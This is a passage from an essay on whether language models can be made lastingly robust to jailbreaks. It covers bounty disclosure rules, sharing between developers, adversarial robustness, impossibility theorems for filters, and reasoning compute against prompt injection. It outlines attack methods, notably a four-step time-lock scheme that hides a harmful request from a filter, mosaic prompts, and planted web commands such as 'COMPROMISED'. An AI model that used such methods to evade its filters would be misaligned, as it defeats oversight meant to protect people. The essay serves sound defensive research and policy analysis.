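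Some secrecy in bounty programmes is sensible, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has repaired it could cause a surge in harmful use. But Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without permission, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company, which could then remain exposed after the first developer has repaired its own model.

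Anthropic took a more open approach to cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can report one through the company's programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish their findings at a time agreed with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, which may discourage people from searches that would take weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure, since Anthropic kept the stricter rules for weapons jailbreaks.

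They want other developers to adopt similar rules, with year-round programmes, public criteria for severity and non-disclosure agreements that partly expire once the flaw is fixed. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and rate each report, warn all affected developers and governments at the same time, and publish how long fixes took. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre.

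A clearinghouse would make the parts of the formula measurable for the first time, because outsiders could see how many attacks appeared and how long each took to fix. But it would also hold working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. Software makers can normally patch a flaw in the agreed few months before its details are published, whereas some jailbreaks might still work when that period ended. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish only a general description, which reduces this risk but could still give a skilled attacker a useful hint.

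### Sharing between developers

Developers have some arrangements for warning each other. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement, signed by members of the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as the people behind attacks, and dangerous model capabilities. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. If officials had had such a warning system in June, they might have received Amazon's findings together with Anthropic's comparison of other models.

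Sharing matters because someone refused by one model can try another, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release for the test by Timm and colleagues, points out. A developer may repair its own model in a day, but attackers can still use the attack elsewhere until every comparably capable model has a similar repair.

The same test gives reason to doubt that better information is enough. Google DeepMind belongs to the Forum, yet 16 months after the agreement FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, using public techniques that Google could have learned about without a confidential warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum's members to publish how much they use the agreement, which would help show whether warnings arrive too late or developers fail to act on them.

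## Is a lastingly robust model attainable?

Long-term investment in better protections is worthwhile only if researchers can find them. Supporters of fast repair doubt that anyone will soon build a model that keeps resisting new attacks without updates, and a decade of failed defences is evidence for their view. Developers who train against automated attacks can reply that the newest models resist far more attacks than older ones did, and that nobody has shown a limit to this improvement. The dispute matters less for structural defences, such as limits on an agent's tools, because these hold even when an attacker deceives the model.

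### The record on image classifiers

Around 2013, researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which gives advice on testing defences, notes that such changes can often reduce a classifier's accuracy from better than human to no better than random guessing.

Nasr and colleagues recount that researchers proposed many defences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. The attacks worked well because a picture is a grid of numbers, and software can calculate how each number affects the classifier's error and then adjust them all at once. This method takes little computation and broke defences far more effectively than people could, whereas in most of computer security the best attacks still depend on human ingenuity. Some teams tried to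 detect altered pictures, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that newer attacks defeated those detectors too.

Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand the most damaging changes to its input that a search can find, is a partial exception. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a classifier with about 1 billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The classifier recognised 83.9% of unaltered pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. When an attacker could change every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, it recognised 71%, more than 10 percentage points better than earlier classifiers. The attack still made it fail on about 13 more pictures in every 100.

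That protection covers only the changes searched during training. It may not hold against larger changes, a sticker on the object or a rotated picture. Researchers accepted this limit because a classifier that fails against invisible changes is clearly not robust, so small changes made a useful minimum test.

### Proofs of robustness

Even within the permitted changes, a stronger search might find a harmful one that the testers missed. Certified robustness removes this doubt with a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and chooses the class that the classifier gives most often. A small change by an attacker has little effect on this vote because the noise is much larger. The answer stays the same as long as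 the size of the change is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the winning class gets 90% of the vote. Then the certified radius is R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who changes a single colour value has to change it by more than 0.64 to have any chance of success. But the guarantee covers very little if the attacker changes every value. An ordinary picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and changing them all by half a step on the usual 255-step scale would exceed the certified radius.

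Such a proof needs an exact definition of a wrong answer and a limit on what the attacker may change. For language models, both are usually missing. A wrong answer is easy to define for an image classifier, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to judge whether a language model's instructions for a bomb would work. An attacker can also send a language model any text, so a proof that covered every 20-token ending to a request would not cover the same request rewritten as a poem.

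### Theorems about what filters cannot do

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to prove in *LLM Censorship* that filters must fail. They start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. So if a model can write programs, no filter can correctly sort all of them into harmful and harmless.

Real computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore add an argument that works for short answers too:

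1. A harmful answer remains harmful when the model encodes it, provided that the user can decode it.
2. The model can apply any code that the user describes.
3. For any harmless-looking answer, some code would turn a harmful answer into exactly that text.
4. The filter does not know which codes the user knows, so it cannot rule out that the text is a harmful answer in disguise.
5. A filter that must stop every harmful answer therefore has to block everything.

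The third step is much harder in practice than in mathematics. A user has to choose the code before seeing the answer and explain it to the model, and a filter can block the gibberish that ordinary ciphers produce. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the prompt with the answer, so it has information that the filter in the proof lacks. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not cover filters on prompts, though a user could supply the code as a program whose effect is hard to predict without running it.

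Glukhov and colleagues' warning about "mosaic prompts" is harder to answer. A user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. For example, each function of a ransomware program may have a legitimate use. Even a perfect filter on each conversation would miss this. They recommend standard computer security measures, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

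In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out exactly when a filter can block every forbidden answer and allow every permitted one. If a model can produce any text of any length, such a filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. An algorithm can always decide whether a text contains a banned phrase, but not whether a program will ever take a harmful action. A program could run a calculation first and take the harmful action only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can predict for every calculation whether it will finish.

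Amer and colleagues acknowledge limits to their impossibility theorem. A model with a maximum answer length has only finitely many possible answers, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. For any pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks as few permitted ones as one likes. A proof that perfection is impossible therefore matters little to a developer who could accept one serious jailbreak in ten years. Amer and colleagues add that software can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes every action and can stop any of them, which supports structural defences for agents.

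### Hiding a request from a cheaper filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that is more troubling for real filters because it concerns the filter's computing power rather than perfection. The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is realistic, since Anthropic's newest filters need far less compute than the model they protect. It also assumes that harmless prompts vary a lot and that time-lock puzzles exist.

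A time-lock puzzle takes a long time to solve, but its author can calculate the answer quickly. The puzzle that Ball and colleagues use starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two prime numbers. Take n = 55, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. Somebody who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. That remainder is 16, and 2^16 takes only four squarings, which give the answer 31. Everyone else would have to do a million squarings. Anyone can factor 55, of course, but real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits. An attacker could use such a puzzle as follows:

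1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random data.
2. A language model normally writes by choosing randomly among likely next words. The attacker makes those choices with the random-looking data instead, which produces an ordinary, harmless-looking prompt.
3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.
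4. The main model works backwards from the prompt to the hidden data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness can exist, but they admit that the one they construct is contrived. They do not show an ordinary chatbot performing the fourth step; somebody would have to build or train a model to do it. They argue that weaknesses that look artificial in theory sometimes cause real losses. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly contrived flaw in a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network to steal more than $60 million.

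The encrypted web page that deceived Grok partly supports their argument, because Grok decrypted instructions that a filter could not read. But the encrypted instructions looked like meaningless characters rather than ordinary prose, and a filter could have checked the text after Grok decrypted it.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters on a model's answers, and this result can apply even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is very hard to work out, such as their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. It doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognise, as in a plain recipe for a poison.

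These theorems cover only filters that cannot look inside the model. They do not apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads numbers the main model calculates, or to any defence that changes the model's training. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgement cannot be separate from its intelligence. This supports investing in the model itself, but does not prove that a robust model is impossible.

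A narrower result applies to filters that rewrite dangerous prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot do all three of the following: leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every answer safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. A filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must leave prompts at 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe.

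A prompt on the boundary may do little harm, but Bhatt and colleagues show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if danger rises steeply enough beyond it. They give input classifiers as an example of the defences their theorem is meant to cover, but their list of exceptions includes classifiers that block prompts. Blocking avoids the problem because it treats two very similar prompts on either side of the boundary differently. Most of the filters that developers use work this way, so the theorem hardly applies to them.

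### Is the problem getting harder?

Rando and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, make a case for pessimism that depends less on theorems. Researchers failed to solve a narrow problem with exact rules, they argue, and have now moved to a much broader one with vague rules. They give several reasons why progress is harder to achieve and to measure:

- Software searches less efficiently through text than through the colour values of a picture, so testers cannot easily find the worst attack.
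- Attackers have more freedom. Someone who retrains an open-weight model doesn't care if it gets worse at everything else, as long as it reveals the dangerous information.
- Language models usually judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that uses a similar model as its filter may score almost perfectly because it misses the same answers as the judge.

The claim that people find better attacks than software is weaker than it was in early 2025, because GPT-Red has since beaten human red-teamers in OpenAI's replica of a contest. Better automated attackers help defenders test the worst case, which answers part of the complaint.

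Rando and colleagues also consider the more hopeful argument that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than making a classifier robust. A classifier must reject a false cat and still recognise real ones, whereas a language model should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can obtain the explanation in pieces by asking innocent questions, which is the mosaic problem again.

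Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but distinguish between the average attack and the worst one. A model may refuse nearly all attacks and still give a dangerous answer to a persistent expert. The UK AI Security Institute's results fit this, since attacks took its experts longer but still succeeded. Rando and colleagues would like researchers who want to understand robustness to choose small, exactly defined problems, where they could at least tell whether they were making progress.

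### More thinking before the answer

The most direct evidence that a lastingly robust model may be attainable comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks they used. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker had written to make it answer "42". In another, it had to look up a fact on a web page that contained planted commands to reply "COMPROMISED". As the models spent more computation on reasoning, the attacks' success rates often fell towards zero.

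This did not happen reliably with requests for harmful information. The attacker could often word a request so that it was unclear whether answering would break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot close loopholes in a vague one. Extra reasoning therefore looks more promising against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the user's instructions can determine what the agent should do when it encounters an injected prompt.

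In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They either cut off the model's reasoning at a set length or used the word "Wait" to prompt it to continue. The table gives the approximate share of attacks that individual models resisted.

| Attack and model | What Wu and colleagues checked | 100 tokens of reasoning | 16,000 tokens of reasoning |
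|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, QwQ-32B | Final answer | 35% | 75% |
| Extracting a secret, QwQ-32B | Final answer | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-8B | Final answer | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B | Written reasoning | 90% | below 20% |

The last row shows what can happen when an attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens include such a token is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p = 0.01%, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A company can hide the reasoning, but an agent that uses tools while it reasons might still send an email before it reaches its final answer.

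Wu and colleagues used prepared attacks and explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training, and when the attack resembles the model's training data. Extra reasoning may therefore extend the protection training provides, but it is less likely to stop a wholly unfamiliar attack.

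Attackers can use more computation too, for example by generating many answers to each prompt. Each extra answer gives them another chance to succeed. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded much more often when they also included a known adversarial string.

### Larger models

Making models larger has improved robustness much less than making them reason longer. In a 2024 study cited by Zaremba and colleagues, Howe and colleagues found that larger models without special training were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably. Ren and colleagues, whom Zaremba and colleagues also cite, found that models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak tests.

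The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *INFUSE*, a benchmark for prompt injection, reports attack success rates of 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 nano. The small model may have done better than the other two partly because it could not carry out the attacker's task, much as small models may have failed to understand the harmful poems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an even lower rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit stopped its runs early.

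These results fit the UK AI Security Institute's finding that general ability explains little of the variation in robustness. Size may still help developers who also train against attacks. AdvXL made image classifiers more robust by adversarially training larger models on larger datasets.

### Who pays more

A defence that can be beaten in principle can still last if attacks take too much computation. Encryption lasts for this reason, because making a key one bit longer adds almost no work for the user but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. No defence for language models is known to give its user such an advantage, and Ball and colleagues' puzzle gives the advantage to the attacker.

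Zaremba and colleagues measured the model's reasoning and the attacker's effort, such as prompt length or number of attempts, in the same experiments and charted attack success against both. When the model reasoned more, the attacker often had to make more effort. However, prompt lengths and attempts are hard to convert into money, so the charts don't show which side had the economic advantage.

The defender also has to pay for extra reasoning on many harmless requests. If that reasoning costs one cent per request, a service with 10,000 requests a day pays $100 a day. If 100 of those requests are attacks, the defender spends $1 per attack, even if most of the attacks would have failed anyway. The expense is easier to justify than most security spending because reasoning also improves ordinary answers.

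FAR.AI's tests of the two best-protected models suggest that developers can raise the cost of an attack well above a hobbyist's budget, but a government could pay far more. Automated attackers are also improving, so a defence will last only if it raises the cost of an attack faster than automation lowers it.

### What would change people's minds

A long public test would be more informative than another theorem. A developer could freeze a model and its filters for a year, publish the design, and offer perhaps $1 million for a universal jailbreak. The developer would not ban attackers for repeated attempts and would have to keep false refusals below a set limit. Anthropic's public challenge had some of these features, but participants beat the system within a week.

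If a system survived the full year, supporters of fast repair would have good reason to shift funding to whatever had protected it. They could still object that the best attackers had stayed away or kept their methods secret. A prize well above the black-market price of a jailbreak would weaken that objection. Rando and colleagues might also give weight to a smaller success, such as an image classifier that recognises altered pictures nearly as well as ordinary ones. That would end the run of failures on the simplest version of the problem, though it would not show that language models can be made similarly robust.

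Lasting robustness would look less attainable if developers spent far more on it over several generations of models and attackers still succeeded with the same budget. A working version of Ball and colleagues' hidden request on an ordinary commercial model would count heavily against filters, especially if probes inside the model failed to detect it. Evidence that adaptive attackers can cancel out the benefit of extra reasoning would also count heavily against optimism.

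A year without a successful attack would be more useful for a model that is soon replaced than for one that stays in use for a long time. A developer that replaces its hosted model every nine months needs protection that lasts nine months. Copies of an open-weight model can stay in use much longer, and attackers can keep studying them in private.
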